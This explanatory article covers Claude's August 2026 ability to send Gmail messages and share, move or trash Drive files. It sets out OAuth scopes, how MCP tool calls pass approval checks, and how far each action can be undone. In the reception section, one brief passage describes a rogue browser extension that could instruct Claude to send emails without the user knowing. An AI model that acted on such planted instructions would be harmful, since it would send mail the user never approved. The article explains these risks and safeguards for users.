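# Claude's ability to send Gmail messages and manage Google Drive files

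## What changed in August 2026

On 18 August 2026, Anthropic began letting Claude, its AI assistant, send, reply to and forward email from a user's Gmail account, and share, move and trash files in Google Drive. Until then, Claude could read a user's mail and write drafts, but a person had to press Send.

Claude connects to Gmail and Drive, which are part of Google Workspace, through connectors. A connector lets Claude read from another service and, in some cases, act in it. Anthropic's *Use connectors to extend Claude's capabilities* gives the examples of searching files in Drive and sending messages in Slack, a workplace chat program. Once the user signs in to the other service and grants access, Claude has the same access there as the user, so it cannot open a file that the user cannot open.

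A write action changes something outside the chat, such as sending an email or sharing a file. Searching an inbox is not a write action because it leaves the inbox unchanged. The August release added only write actions, so people immediately asked whether Claude would check with the user before taking them.

Anthropic offers Claude for free and on several paid plans. Pro, Max and Ultra are subscriptions for individuals. Ultra is a recent name. According to an editor's note in Anthropic's *Claude takes research to new places* (2025), mentions of Max from before 30 October 2026 cover what are now the Max and Ultra plans. Team and Enterprise are for organizations, where someone with the Owner role sets the rules for everyone's account.

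### The announcement

Anthropic announced the change in a five-sentence post from Claude's account on X, which traeai (2026), a Chinese-language site that summarizes AI news, reproduced in full. Anthropic wrote that users could ask Claude to reply to an email thread, and Claude would draft and send the reply. It added, "You control when it needs your approval," and said the feature was available on all paid plans. The post had about 679,000 views when traeai copied it. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a list of product changes, has no entry for the day of the announcement.

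Anthropic's support page *Use Google Workspace connectors* gave a fuller account than the post. It added that, by default, Claude asked for approval before sending, replying to or forwarding an email, and before sharing, moving or trashing a file.

The table compares Claude's abilities shortly before and just after the announcement. The "before" column relies mainly on O'Callaghan's *Claude Gmail integration*, a guide from Fyxer, which sells its own email assistant. The "after" column follows the support page as it stood at launch.

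| Task | Before 18 August 2026 | At launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: search and read messages | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: write and save drafts | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: organize mail with labels | Yes | Yes |
| Gmail: send, reply and forward | No; the user sent each draft from Gmail | Yes, with approval by default |
| Gmail: read the contents of attachments | No, only details such as file name and type | No, only such details |
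| Drive: find and read files | Yes | Yes |
| Drive: save files that Claude has made | Yes | Yes |
| Drive: share, move and trash files | No | Yes, with approval by default |

Anthropic has since relaxed the limit on attachments. According to a later version of its *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude can open attachments of up to about 12 megabytes, unless an organization's settings prevent it.

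### From reading to sending

Anthropic first connected Claude to Gmail and Google Calendar on 15 April 2025, in a read-only beta for paying users. Claude could search a user's email, review documents in Google Docs and look up calendar commitments, and its answers cited the messages or files behind them. It could not send emails or schedule events, according to Digital Watch's *Claude can now read your Gmail and Docs* and Anthropic's support page *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations*.

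Drafting came next, though its date is uncertain because Anthropic's release notes do not record it. *Claude for Gmail* (2025), Anthropic's web page for the server behind the connector, lists composing drafts among the functions and carries a 2025 copyright line, though the text may have been edited later without changing that line. The only explicit date is in a vendor's blog post, CallSphere's *Claude Now Integrates with Google Workspace*, which dates the whole integration, drafting included, to 24 February 2026. That date is wrong for the integration as a whole, which was ten months old by then, but Anthropic did launch new tools that day for Claude Cowork, its product for longer office tasks. Business Today (2026) reported that these tools worked directly with Drive and Gmail, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Claude Beyond Chat Into Enterprise Workflows* counted Calendar, Drive and Gmail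 among the new connectors. Drafting therefore arrived after April 2025 and most likely no later than the end of February 2026.

Claude seems to have gained the ability to change calendars later still. CallSphere's summary of the February release mentions only viewing events and checking availability. When O'Callaghan wrote, in 2026 but before the August change, Claude could also create, update and delete events, find a time that suited everyone and answer invitations. Anthropic's *Google Calendar* now lists tools for all of these. If CallSphere's summary was complete, Anthropic added the new abilities between late February and mid-August.

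For a while before the August release, Claude could delete a meeting from a user's calendar but could not send an email. O'Callaghan took this for a deliberate choice by Anthropic, since the connectors could evidently act for the user elsewhere, and email was the one place where a person still checked everything that went out. The sign-in process supports that interpretation. When a user connected Gmail, Google's consent screen already mentioned permission to send email, and Anthropic explained at the time that it had not switched the function on. The August release used this existing permission.

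Before August, users who wanted a language model to send Gmail messages could link the two through an automation service. They could also build their own connector with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard behind Claude's connectors, and handle the security themselves. Another option was Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, which lets Claude read and click through websites. In September 2025 Anthropic improved the extension so that Claude could navigate Gmail without direction at every click. The August release built sending into the ordinary Gmail connector, so users no longer needed these workarounds.

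On 7 July 2026, six weeks before the Gmail announcement, Anthropic added write tools to its Microsoft 365 connector. These let Claude draft, send and organize email, manage calendar events, change mailbox settings, and create and update files in OneDrive and SharePoint. Access to Teams, Microsoft's chat program, stayed read-only.

The two releases differ most in whose approval they require. Before anyone in an organization can use the Microsoft write tools, an administrator of Microsoft Entra, which controls the organization's Microsoft accounts, must consent to broader permissions, and an administrator must also enable the tools. For Gmail, the Owner of a Team or Enterprise plan must turn on the connector, and a Google administrator may have to mark Claude as a trusted application. A person with an individual Claude plan and a personal Gmail account needs no one else's approval, so the Gmail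 release made sending available to people who have no IT department to set limits for them.

OpenAI's ChatGPT also had a way to send Gmail messages. Alongside its report on the Claude launch, *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply*, TechRadar linked to a first-person article by a writer who had used ChatGPT to send an email without opening Gmail and then "found the catch".

### Who has the feature

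The announcement limited the feature to paid plans. TechRadar and Schoon's 9to5Google article, *Claude can now send emails in Gmail, even without your approval*, repeated the limit. But Anthropic's support page lists the Google Workspace connectors as available to all users, and it includes sending among their functions without requiring a paid plan for it. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* states that readers don't need a paid subscription.

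Part of the confusion arises because Anthropic's wording is older than Claude's ability to send email. Connectors began as a paid feature. Engadget's *Anthropic beefs up Claude's free tier* reported that Anthropic opened them to free users in February 2026, and 9to5Mac named the Google Workspace apps among those included. O'Callaghan's citation shows that Anthropic was already describing the Google connectors as open to users generally when Claude could still only write drafts. The description is therefore good evidence that a free user can connect Gmail, but weaker evidence that the same user can send from it.

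Another page on Anthropic's website, in its product documentation, still describes the Gmail connector as read-only and restricts it to the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans. But the connector's entry in Anthropic's public directory, Anthropic's *Gmail*, lists tools named send_message, reply and forward. The mention of Ultra suggests that someone edited the documentation around the end of October 2026 or later, well after sending had arrived, and left the read-only description in place. Because the page is wrong about what the connector does, it is also a poor guide to who may use it.

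Paying subscribers have the feature, though those who use Claude through an organization need an Owner to allow it. Free users probably have it too, because Engadget's guide, which is specifically about sending email, matches the support page. Only the announcement clearly suggests otherwise, and Anthropic may have widened access since then.

### Reception

Much of the press coverage led with the possibility that Claude would send mail unsupervised. Schoon's headline described it sending mail "even without your approval", and TechRadar's described it writing and sending emails "without asking for permission". Both articles reported further down that Claude asked for approval by default. The short post on X had encouraged this emphasis by saying that Claude "drafts and sends the response" without mentioning the default.

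The setting described in the headlines was optional and was not the default at launch. A connector gives Claude a set of tools, each for a single operation such as replying to a message. Each tool has its own permission, and Engadget lists the options as Always allow, Needs approval and Block. By default, tools that only read were set to Always allow and tools that write or delete were set to Needs approval, so a user who connected Gmail and changed nothing could check every message before it was sent. If the user switched the reply tool to Always allow, Claude could send replies the user had not seen. On Team and Enterprise plans, Owners decided whether members could choose Always allow. Schoon and TechRadar both pointed out that even with approval off, the user still had to ask for the email.

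That default has since changed. In late October 2026, Anthropic began making Auto mode the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team plans. In Auto mode, an automated check replaces most approvals.

People who welcomed the feature mostly did so because it saves effort. In *Anthropic Connectors Integrate Google Productivity Apps Natively Into Claude*, an analysis for the trade publication Cloud Wars, Smith (2026) valued being able to work with mail, calendar and files without switching between applications. Smith expects people to reach all their data through an increasingly unified interface and to focus more on their work and less on the software. Engadget argued more modestly that letting Claude answer some emails frees the mind for other jobs. A Fyxer survey of 5,000 office workers in Britain and the United States suggests that email is a burden, taking an average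 of 4.3 hours a day, with 29 messages a day that need a response. Fyxer sells a remedy for this problem, so its figures call for some care.

The worries were more varied. Language models sometimes state false things with confidence, a fault known as hallucination, and Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* warned that the consequences could be severe in a message that nobody had reviewed. An X user quoted by TechRadar feared that Claude might reveal the user's costs to a client or pass on another client's intellectual property, adding that "Claude can apologize but not get your client back". Another joked that the hard part would be "the apology email it sends next". These two remarks come from a long stream of replies and are little evidence of how users in general felt, but the one about clients points to a real difference between a draft and a sent message, because the user can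 correct a draft before a mistake reaches the person it could harm.

Elton Jones, writing in Tom's Guide, also worried that a rogue browser extension might ask Claude to send emails without the user's knowledge. Researchers had recently found a flaw in Claude's Chrome extension that could let such extensions read a user's data and take actions in the user's accounts. Jones also doubted that Claude's emails would pass for a person's own writing, and admitted to being uneasy even about pasting an email into a chatbot to get a draft reply.

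The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the launch in its public database of AI incidents and hazards, under the title *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026). An AI system generated the entry's text, and the OECD does not present such entries as its official view. The entry classifies the launch as a "hazard", meaning that it could plausibly lead to harm, because no one had reported an actual incident by 19 August, one day after the launch. It describes possible damage to reputations and breaches of privacy when a user has turned approval off.

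Enthusiasts and skeptics gave new users much the same advice. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude can now do almost anything you want in Gmail and Drive*, thought review before sending was especially useful for work email, where accuracy matters most. Engadget suggested starting with approval on and relaxing it once the quality and tone of Claude's replies were acceptable. Tom's Guide recommended keeping it on for every message.

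## How a request reaches Gmail or Drive

Claude can access a user's mailbox or files only by requesting operations from a server. The server can do only what the user allowed when connecting the account.

### Signing in with Google

To connect Gmail, a user finds the connector in Anthropic's directory and selects Connect. A Google page opens, where the user signs in and sees which data and services the application is requesting. If the user agrees, Google issues an access token, a string of characters that works like a temporary key. This procedure follows OAuth, a standard that lets a user give an application limited access to an account without sharing the password.

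An access token can expire after an hour. An application can also obtain a refresh token and exchange it for new access tokens, so the user doesn't have to keep signing in. According to Anthropic, a user connects Drive once, and Claude can then use it in any conversation where the user turns the connector on. Access therefore normally lasts until someone withdraws it.

Each token comes with scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail. The table shows the scopes listed in two Google developer guides, *Configure the Gmail MCP server* and *Configure the Drive MCP server*. Anthropic's connectors very probably use the same servers, so they are likely to request similar scopes.

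| Scope | What it allows | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | View messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.compose | Manage drafts and send emails | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Read, write and send emails, but not delete them permanently without using the trash | Restricted |
| gmail.settings.basic (only for creating filters) | See and change settings and filters | Restricted |
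| drive.readonly | See and download all of the user's files | Restricted |
| drive.file | See, edit, create and delete only the files that the user uses with the application | Non-sensitive |

The wording of gmail.compose explains why the consent screen mentioned sending even when Claude could only write drafts. Every scope in Google's list of Gmail scopes that covers drafts also covers sending, so an application that saves drafts must request permission to send as well.

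The same wording limits the user's choice at sign-in. Google's *How to handle granular permissions* explains that when an application requests several permissions, users can grant some and refuse others, for example by allowing access to Calendar but not to Gmail. But they can't use Google's consent screen to allow drafts and refuse sending, so users who want that have to set it in Claude.

With the Drive scopes drive.readonly and drive.file, an application can read all of a user's files but can change only those the user has used with it. Anthropic says Claude can share, move and trash files in Drive, and mentions no such restriction. Either Anthropic's connector requests a broader scope called drive, which Google says covers changes to all of a user's files, or Claude can change fewer files than Anthropic's description suggests. Users can look for the requested scope on the consent screen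 when they connect.

### How Google reviews applications

Google sorts scopes into three classes. Non-sensitive scopes give the narrowest access and require only basic verification of the application. Sensitive scopes give access to specific user data and require more verification. Restricted scopes give wide access and require the strictest review. Google classifies gmail.send, which lets an application send mail but not read it, as sensitive, and gmail.readonly as restricted. Google evidently considers access to a whole mailbox riskier than sending from it.

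A developer who requests restricted scopes must explain why narrower ones would not be enough and submit a video showing how a user grants access and what the application does with each scope. If the application can handle the data on a server, a Google-approved assessor must examine its security at least every 12 months, according to Google's *Restricted scope verification*. This rule should apply to Claude because Anthropic's servers store the data that connectors retrieve.

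The security assessment checks that an application can handle data safely and delete it when a user asks. It does not test whether a language model chooses the right recipient for an email.

### Withdrawing access

A user can end the connection from Claude or from their Google Account. In Claude, the connector's page has a Disconnect button, which signs Claude out of Google, and a Remove option, which takes the connector off the user's Claude account. In the Google Account, the user opens the page for linked apps, finds Claude under "Access to your Google Account", and selects See details and then Remove access. Google says the application can't access the account after that.

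Turning the connector off in a chat's menu only keeps Claude from using it in that conversation and leaves Google's permission in place. Disconnecting the connector doesn't unsend emails Claude has already sent, and messages Claude has read remain in the chat until the user deletes the chat.

### How Claude uses a tool

A token gives access to an account, but Claude also needs a way to turn a sentence into an operation on a mailbox. MCP provides one. An MCP server stands between a service such as Gmail and a language model, and translates the service's responses into a form that the model can use. The connector's tools come from this server. A request passes through these steps:

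1. The Claude app gets the list of tools from the server. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary English and the inputs that the tool accepts.
2. The model picks a tool and fills in the inputs. The result is a tool call, which at this point is only a written request.
3. The app checks whether the call may run. Depending on the settings, it runs the call, blocks it, asks the user, or leaves the decision to an automated check.
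4. If the call may run, the app sends it to the server with the access token, and the server carries out the operation in Gmail or Drive.
5. The result returns to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call.

Because the model only writes the request and other software carries it out, a call that the app blocks never reaches Google.

The descriptions guide Claude's choice of tool, so whoever writes them influences how Claude works. Google's *MCP Reference* says in its description of search_threads that the tool does not return the full text of messages, and recommends get_thread for that. It describes get_message as suited to a single email but not a whole conversation.

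The descriptions also take up space in the conversation. Anthropic suggests that people with ten or more active connectors use the "On demand" setting, which leaves more room for the conversation.

Claude can receive less of a file than a person would see on the screen. When a user attaches a Google Doc from Drive, Claude receives the text without the images. A spreadsheet arrives as plain rows of values, and a slide deck as plain text. Powerdrill's *Claude Gmail and Google Drive Connectors* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells data analysis software, notes that a spreadsheet in this form lacks its formulas, so Claude can't tell from it how a number was calculated. If an attached Google file is larger than about 10 megabytes when exported, Claude receives its name and details but none of its content.

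### Who runs the servers

Google runs a Gmail server and a Drive server on its own domain. It opened both to developers as a public preview in May 2026 and lists Claude among the applications that can connect to them (Google, 2026). This alone does not prove that Claude's ready-made connectors use these servers, because under Google's instructions, Claude users add each one by hand as a custom connector.

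According to Anthropic's documentation, Google builds and runs Claude's Drive connector. Google very likely also runs the server behind the Gmail connector, though the evidence is less direct. Powerdrill reported that Anthropic's directory marked both connectors "Made by Google". Of the 24 tools in the directory's Gmail entry, 23 also appear in Google's guide, including some with distinctive names such as apply_sensitive_thread_label.

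The match for Drive is nearly as close. Google's list includes 10 of the 11 tools in Anthropic's *Google Drive*. The exception is share_file, which performs one of the main actions in the August release. Google's guide mentions sharing files among the actions that need a user's confirmation, so its list of tools may be incomplete or out of date.

Anthropic probably ran the original Gmail server itself and later switched to Google's. Claude's Gmail connector appeared in April 2025, more than a year before Google's public preview, and Anthropic has a web page for its own Gmail server.

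The switch may help explain why Claude could not send email before August. O'Callaghan thought this limit was deliberate. In June 2026, none of the ten Gmail tools on Google's server could send a message. If Claude was already using that server, it had permission to send email but no tool to do it.

Google now decides which tools exist and how to describe them, while Anthropic supplies the model and the app that checks its calls. Anthropic warns in its directory entries for both Gmail and Drive that it does not control which tools developers offer and can't verify that those tools won't change. Google could therefore change what a tool does without any change to Claude.

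### An example: replying to Sam

Suppose that a user types "Reply to Sam that Thursday at 3 works". Sam Ortiz, a colleague, has written to arrange a budget meeting.

Claude first has to find the message. It calls search_threads, perhaps to look for recent mail from anyone named Sam. The server returns a list of email threads with their subjects, senders and recipients, and a short extract from each message. If the user knows two people called Sam, Claude may choose the wrong one. It can ask the user which Sam to answer, but MCP does not require it to.

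The extracts may leave out the part that matters, so Claude calls get_thread to read the whole conversation and finds that Sam offered Thursday at 3 or Friday morning. Choosing the wrong thread can be hard to notice. If Sam also suggested coffee on Thursday in another thread, "Thursday at 3 works" would read just as naturally there. Claude also needs to read to the end of the thread, because Sam may have withdrawn the offer in a later message.

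Claude then writes the answer and proposes a call to the reply tool. The closest published example of the inputs is for create_draft, the tool that saves drafts. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, it takes the recipients' addresses, a subject, the text and, for a reply, an identifier for the original message. A proposed reply to Sam would contain roughly this:

| Part of the proposal | Content |
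|---|---|
| Tool | reply |
| Message to answer | Sam Ortiz's latest message in the thread "Budget meeting" |
| Recipient | Sam Ortiz |
| Text | "Hi Sam, Thursday at 3 works for me." |

If six other people are on the thread, Claude also has to decide whether they should get the reply, because the user didn't specify. Replying to everyone would be harmless in a discussion of meeting times, but less so if the reply included something meant only for Sam.

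The permission check comes next. If the settings require approval, the call waits while the user reviews it. The user should check the recipient and subject as well as the text, because the text would be the same if Claude had picked the wrong contact or thread.

Google has built its own confirmation step into the servers. For a sensitive action such as sending an email, the server can send the app a form that the user must answer before the action goes ahead. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2025) defines this method. Google provides a second address with fewer tools for apps that can't show these forms. Anthropic says that in Auto mode Claude can send an email without asking the user, so Google's form evidently does not appear before every message Claude sends.

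Once the call passes, Gmail sends the reply from the user's own address. The server reports the result to Claude, which tells the user that the email was sent. If the reply went to the wrong Sam, the user has to send another email explaining the mistake.

A request about Drive follows the same path. If asked to share the launch plan with a colleague, Claude would call search_files to find it, perhaps get_file_permissions to see who already has access, and then share_file. The likely mistakes are choosing an old version of the plan or sharing it with someone else who has the colleague's first name.

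### Google's limits on volume

Google limits how many emails a user can send in a day across all mail programs, so messages sent by Claude count toward the same total as those sent from a phone or browser. When the user exceeds the limit, Gmail refuses further messages and returns an error with a time to try again. According to Google's *Resolve errors*, these refusals can continue for several hours. A large mailing by Claude could therefore leave the user unable to send email for part of the day.

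After a user exceeds the limit, several minutes can also pass before the first error, and some extra messages may go out in that time.

A separate quota limits how fast an application can make requests of any kind. Nylas (2026), a company that sells email tools to developers, reports that applications in projects created since 1 May 2026 may use 6,000 units per minute for each user. Reading a thread uses 40 units and sending a message uses 100, so the limit is 150 threads or 60 emails a minute. Some older projects keep their previous quotas for now, so Claude's may be different. Google also plans to charge developers for use above a daily threshold, after 90 days' notice.

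These quotas mainly protect Google's systems from overload. They might slow Claude down if it tried to read thousands of old threads, but a single email is far below any of the limits, so they wouldn't stop Claude from sending one to the wrong person.

### What Claude can reach

The access token Claude uses belongs to one Google account, and Google checks each request against that account's permissions. Claude therefore can't exceed the user's own access, even if it misunderstands a request or someone tricks it.

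A person's own access is usually wide, however. A mailbox may hold years of contracts, medical results, private conversations and password reset links. Drive includes files that other people have shared with the user, so connecting one employee's account can give Claude access to documents that belong to a whole department. Claude can also send email to any address the user can, inside or outside the organization.

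Anthropic says that Claude looks at this data only when a request calls for it, and retrieves the minimum it needs. This describes how Claude should behave, but the token would allow it to read much more. An organization can narrow access by blocking some of the tools for all its members.

Claude can access only the account that the user has connected. Powerdrill warns that if someone with both a work and a personal account connects the wrong one, searches come back empty, which looks like a software fault. If a user connects only a work account, Claude cannot access their personal mailbox.

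## What each action does and whether it can be undone

A user can reverse most of what Claude does inside their own mailbox or Drive. For example, they can return an archived email to the inbox in a click or two. Actions that reach other people are harder to reverse, because the sender no longer controls an email once it arrives in a client's inbox.

### The tools

The table groups the tools in Anthropic's directory by purpose and sets each group beside the tools that can reverse it.

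| Purpose | Tools | Tools that can reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail: find and read | search_threads, get_thread, get_message, list_drafts, list_labels, list_filters | Not needed |
| Gmail: write a draft | create_draft | None |
| Gmail: send | send_message, reply, forward | None |
| Gmail: label | create_label, label_message, label_thread, apply_sensitive_message_label, apply_sensitive_thread_label | delete_label, unlabel_message, unlabel_thread |
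| Gmail: mark as spam | mark_message_spam, mark_thread_spam | unmark_message_spam |
| Gmail: trash | trash_message, trash_thread | None |
| Gmail: filter | create_filter | None |
| Drive: find and read | search_files, list_recent_files, read_file_content, download_file_content, get_file_metadata, get_file_permissions | Not needed |
| Drive: add a file | create_file, copy_file | trash_file |
| Drive: change a file | update_file | update_file, in some cases |
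| Drive: share | share_file | None |
| Drive: trash | trash_file | None |

Claude can put an email in the trash, but its connector lists no tools for taking it out, editing a draft, or moving a whole thread out of spam. Users will probably have to do these things themselves in Gmail. Google's guide to its Gmail server does list tools for all three, among them untrash_message and untrash_thread.

Engadget reports that Claude can archive messages, although no tool is named for archiving. Archiving in Gmail means removing the Inbox label, so Claude probably does it with unlabel_message. Gmail also treats Spam and Trash as labels internally, so the tool might work on those labels too.

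Neither list has a tool for emptying the trash or for permanently deleting an email or a file. delete_label is the only tool that deletes anything outright.

Other AI applications may not get the sending tools. *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers* (Al Smith, 2026) reported that Google opened its Workspace servers for general use on 24 November 2026, but that only partners can use the Gmail tools that send, reply to and forward messages. Claude's ready-made connector has these tools, so Anthropic presumably has partner access. If someone connects Google's server to Claude manually, Claude may be able to write drafts but not send them. From 1 February 2027, Google's terms will require AI agents to reach Workspace through these servers, which will make other email assistants more dependent on the access Google grants.

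### Drafts, labels, spam and trash

A draft is the safest thing Claude can write in Gmail, because it stays in the user's drafts folder, where nobody else sees it and the user can delete it. According to Google's reference, the create_draft tool can format the text and add the user's Gmail signature. The recipients are already filled in, so the user should check them before pressing Send.

According to at least one version of Google's reference, the tool can't create drafts with attachments, so a draft that mentions an attached file may not include it. Claude also has no tool for changing a saved draft. If the user asks for a shorter version, Claude may have to save a second draft, and the user then has to pick the right one to send.

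Gmail labels sort mail much as folders do, except that one message can have several. Correspondents can't see them, and Claude can remove a label from a message as easily as it adds one. Deleting the label itself is immediate and permanent, according to HexDocs, a site that hosts documentation for software libraries. This removes the label from every message that had it but doesn't delete the messages. If 400 messages had the label "Tax 2026", someone would have to find them again to relabel them, because a new label with the same name starts out empty.

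Marking a message as spam moves it out of the inbox and may lead Gmail to treat later mail from that sender as spam. Gmail doesn't notify the sender. The user can reverse this by reporting the message as not spam in the Spam folder, or by asking Claude to do so. Claude can mark a whole thread as spam in one step but has to unmark its messages one at a time.

Trashing an email affects only the user's copy. Gmail normally deletes messages in Trash and Spam permanently after 30 days, and until then the user can move them back to the inbox. In an organization, a Workspace administrator can usually restore deleted mail for another 25 days.

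These time limits matter most when Claude handles mail in bulk. If a user asks Claude to clear out old newsletters and it also trashes a receipt, the user may not look for the receipt until tax season, long after Gmail has deleted it. Archiving the newsletters would also remove them from the inbox, without starting the 30-day countdown to deletion.

### Filters act on future mail

A filter is a standing rule that Gmail applies to each new message that matches it, whether or not Claude is running. The other Gmail actions affect messages that already exist.

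A filter has criteria and an action. Glama's *create_filter* describes the usual options in a tool that another developer built on the same Gmail interface. The criteria can include the sender, the subject, attachments or a search query, and the action can add or remove a label or forward the message. Claude's create_filter tool may allow less.

Suppose a user asks Claude to keep newsletters out of the inbox, and Claude creates a filter that archives every message containing the word "unsubscribe". Airlines, banks and online shops also put that word at the bottom of their messages. For the next few weeks, booking changes and payment reminders skip the inbox, and the user sees nothing wrong because the inbox doesn't show that any messages are missing.

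Claude can list a mailbox's filters but has no tool for deleting one, so the user has to do that in Gmail's settings, under "Filters and Blocked Addresses". Deleting a filter stops it from acting on new mail but doesn't move earlier mail back. In the newsletter example, the user would have to search the archive for the missing messages. If the filter had sent them to the trash, any that had been there for more than 30 days would be gone, and if it had forwarded them, the recipients would still have them.

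A user can limit the risk of a filter by first asking Claude to search with the same criteria and show the results. If they include a bank statement, the rule is too broad. A filter that only adds a label is much safer than one that archives or trashes messages, since the mail still appears in the inbox.

### Sending, replying and forwarding

The send_message tool starts a new conversation, reply answers an existing message, and forward sends an existing message to someone else. In each case the recipient gets a copy that the user can't take back.

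Forwarding needs the most care because it usually passes on other people's words. A user who asks Claude to forward a supplier's latest offer may forget that the same email contains an internal discussion of prices further down, which anyone reading only the new text at the top would miss.

Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages* explains that an Undo button appears in the bottom left of the Gmail window just after the user sends a message, and that the user can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds. Gmail delays sending the message for that period, and the option may be missing outside the web version, according to the University of Alaska's *Undo Send in Gmail*. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* explains that the user can't recall the message after the delay.

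This delay very probably doesn't apply to email that Claude sends. The Undo button appears in the Gmail window where a person pressed Send, whereas Claude's request goes through a server. Google's developer documentation describes the send operation as delivering the message to the To, Cc and Bcc recipients, and doesn't mention a waiting period. Claude also has no tool for cancelling a message, so it is safest to assume that an email leaves as soon as the tool runs.

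Anyone who wants a few seconds to undo a send can ask Claude for a draft and send it from Gmail, where the Undo button works as usual. Some Workspace administrators can remove a delivered message, but only from mailboxes in their own organization.

### Whether recipients can tell

Anthropic's and Google's descriptions of the connector don't mention any notice telling recipients that Claude wrote or sent an email. The email carries the user's name and address, and may include their normal signature, so a recipient would most likely assume the user wrote and sent it.

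When a person sends email from someone else's mailbox, such as an assistant answering for a chief executive, Gmail can name that person in the message. Google (2020) kept this attribution on by default but gave administrators and users ways to hide it.

The other case is closer to Claude's. Google's Workspace Studio lets people build automated tasks, called flows, without writing code. On 17 August 2026, the day before Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages, Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) announced a test version of identity attribution. By default, a new flow's actions appear under the flow's name, with its owner's details visible. Administrators can show the owner's identity instead.

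Google mentions "agent attribution" among the controls that administrators can apply to outside AI agents, which would include Claude. This control may visibly label emails, or it may only record in an organization's logs which agent acted. Google's guide to the Gmail server doesn't specify which.

For now, users decide whether to tell recipients about Claude's role in an email. Those who want to can ask Claude to add a line about it to each email, and check that the line is there. Leaving it out matters little when Claude confirms a meeting time, but it matters more in a condolence letter, or in a negotiation where the other side takes the wording as a sign of the sender's own judgment.

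### Sharing a Drive file

Sharing gives another person access to a file in one of three main roles. A viewer can read the file, a commenter can also leave comments, and an editor can change it. Google's reference for the Drive server shows that a file can also allow its editors to share it, so a user who makes a colleague an editor may also be letting that colleague give others access.

Files also have a general level of visibility, separate from the list of named people:

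| Visibility | Who can open the file |
|---|---|
| Public | Anyone on the internet, who can also find it |
| Unlisted | Anyone with the link, even without signing in |
| Public to the domain | Anyone in the owner's organization |
| Unlisted to the domain | Anyone in the organization who has the link |
| Private | Only people and groups with individual access |

If Claude reports that a file is private, specific people may still have access to it, perhaps including some outside the organization. The get_file_permissions tool shows who they are. Google's public guide to the Drive server leaves out share_file, so it is uncertain which of these roles and levels Claude can set.

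Claude has no tool named for withdrawing a share. To withdraw one, the user opens the file's sharing settings in Drive and removes the person or turns off link access. If the person hasn't opened the file yet, this keeps them from seeing its contents, so for the first few minutes a mistaken share is less serious than a mistaken email. However, Drive normally emails people who gain access, and that email still shows the file's title after the user withdraws the share.

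Once someone has opened a shared file, removing their access only stops them from opening it again. They may have already read, downloaded, printed or copied it. When someone copies a file from a folder they can't change, Drive puts the copy in their own storage. They own the copy, and the owner of the original can't delete it or see what happens to it.

Owners can prevent some of this by setting Drive to block downloading, printing and copying for viewers and commenters, and optionally for editors. They have to do this before the other person opens the file, and the block can't stop anyone from photographing a screen.

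### Moving a file can change who sees it

Moving a file in Drive can give more people access to it. The file normally takes on the permissions of its new folder and keeps any permissions that someone has granted on the file itself.

Moving a file can change who can open it. Suppose a launch plan is in a folder that only the marketing team can open, and the user asks Claude to put it "with the other Acme files". If Claude moves it to a folder that the team shares with Acme, a client, Acme's staff can then read the plan, even though Claude never used the share_file tool. If Claude instead moves a team's budget into the user's personal folder, colleagues who had access through the old folder lose it, and they may find out only when a link stops working.

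Moving a file back to its original folder normally restores its earlier permissions, but people may have read or copied it in the meantime. Some folders have inherited permissions turned off, which makes the effect of a move harder to predict. Before approving a move, the user should check who has access to the destination folder, not only its name.

No tool in Anthropic's Drive list has "move" in its name. Claude most likely moves files with update_file, since Drive records a file's folder as one of its details, along with its title.

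### Trashing, copying, uploading and updating files

Drive permanently deletes files after 30 days in the trash, and the owner can restore them until then. As with email, a Workspace administrator can usually recover an organization's files for a further 25 days. People with shared access to a file can generally still open it while it is in the owner's trash, so trashing is a poor way to cut off access. Colleagues may lose a document they depend on if nobody notices within the 30 days that it was trashed.

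Copies and uploads are easier to undo because they don't change existing files. Claude can upload any type of file, convert it to a Google format and create folders. It can save a file it has made only if the user has turned on code execution and file creation in Claude's settings. The user can reverse any of these actions by trashing the new file or folder.

Drive puts a copy in the same folder as the original if the user can add files there, unless the request specifies a different folder. If a user asks for a private copy of a team document to experiment with, "Copy of Budget" may appear in the team's folder, where everyone can read it. Repeating the request makes another copy, so retrying after an error can leave duplicates.

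Updating is the least clear of the Drive actions. Google's guide lists update_file separately from upload_file_revision, which uploads a new version of a file. Of the two, Claude's connector has only update_file, which suggests that Claude can change a file's details, such as its title or folder, but not its contents. The user can change those details back by hand if they know what they were. Claude's connector also lacks Google's tool for listing earlier versions, so a user who wants an earlier version would need to look for it in Drive.

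### From easily reversed to irreversible

The table runs from the easiest action to reverse to the hardest. It assumes Google's standard 30-day periods.

| Action | Who else may notice | How to reverse it | What remains afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save a draft | Nobody | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Label or archive an email | Nobody | Remove the label or return the email to the inbox | Nothing |
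| Copy or upload a file | People with access to the folder | Trash the new file | Whatever others read or copied |
| Mark an email as spam | Nobody | Report it as not spam within 30 days | Possibly a change in how Gmail treats the sender |
| Trash an email | Nobody | Restore it within 30 days | Nothing |
| Trash a file | People who share the file | Restore it within 30 days | Any disruption to their work |
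| Update a file's details | People who share the file | Set the old details again | Confusion, if links or names changed |
| Create a filter | Anyone who receives mail it forwards | Delete it in Gmail's settings and look for the mail it handled | Forwarded mail, and gaps where Gmail has emptied the trash |
| Delete a label | Nobody | Create it again and reapply it by hand | The loss of the original sorting |
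| Move a file | People who gain or lose access | Move it back | Whatever new readers saw or copied |
| Share a file | The people who gain access | Withdraw access in Drive | Whatever they saw or copied |
| Send, reply or forward | Every recipient | Not possible once sent | The email |

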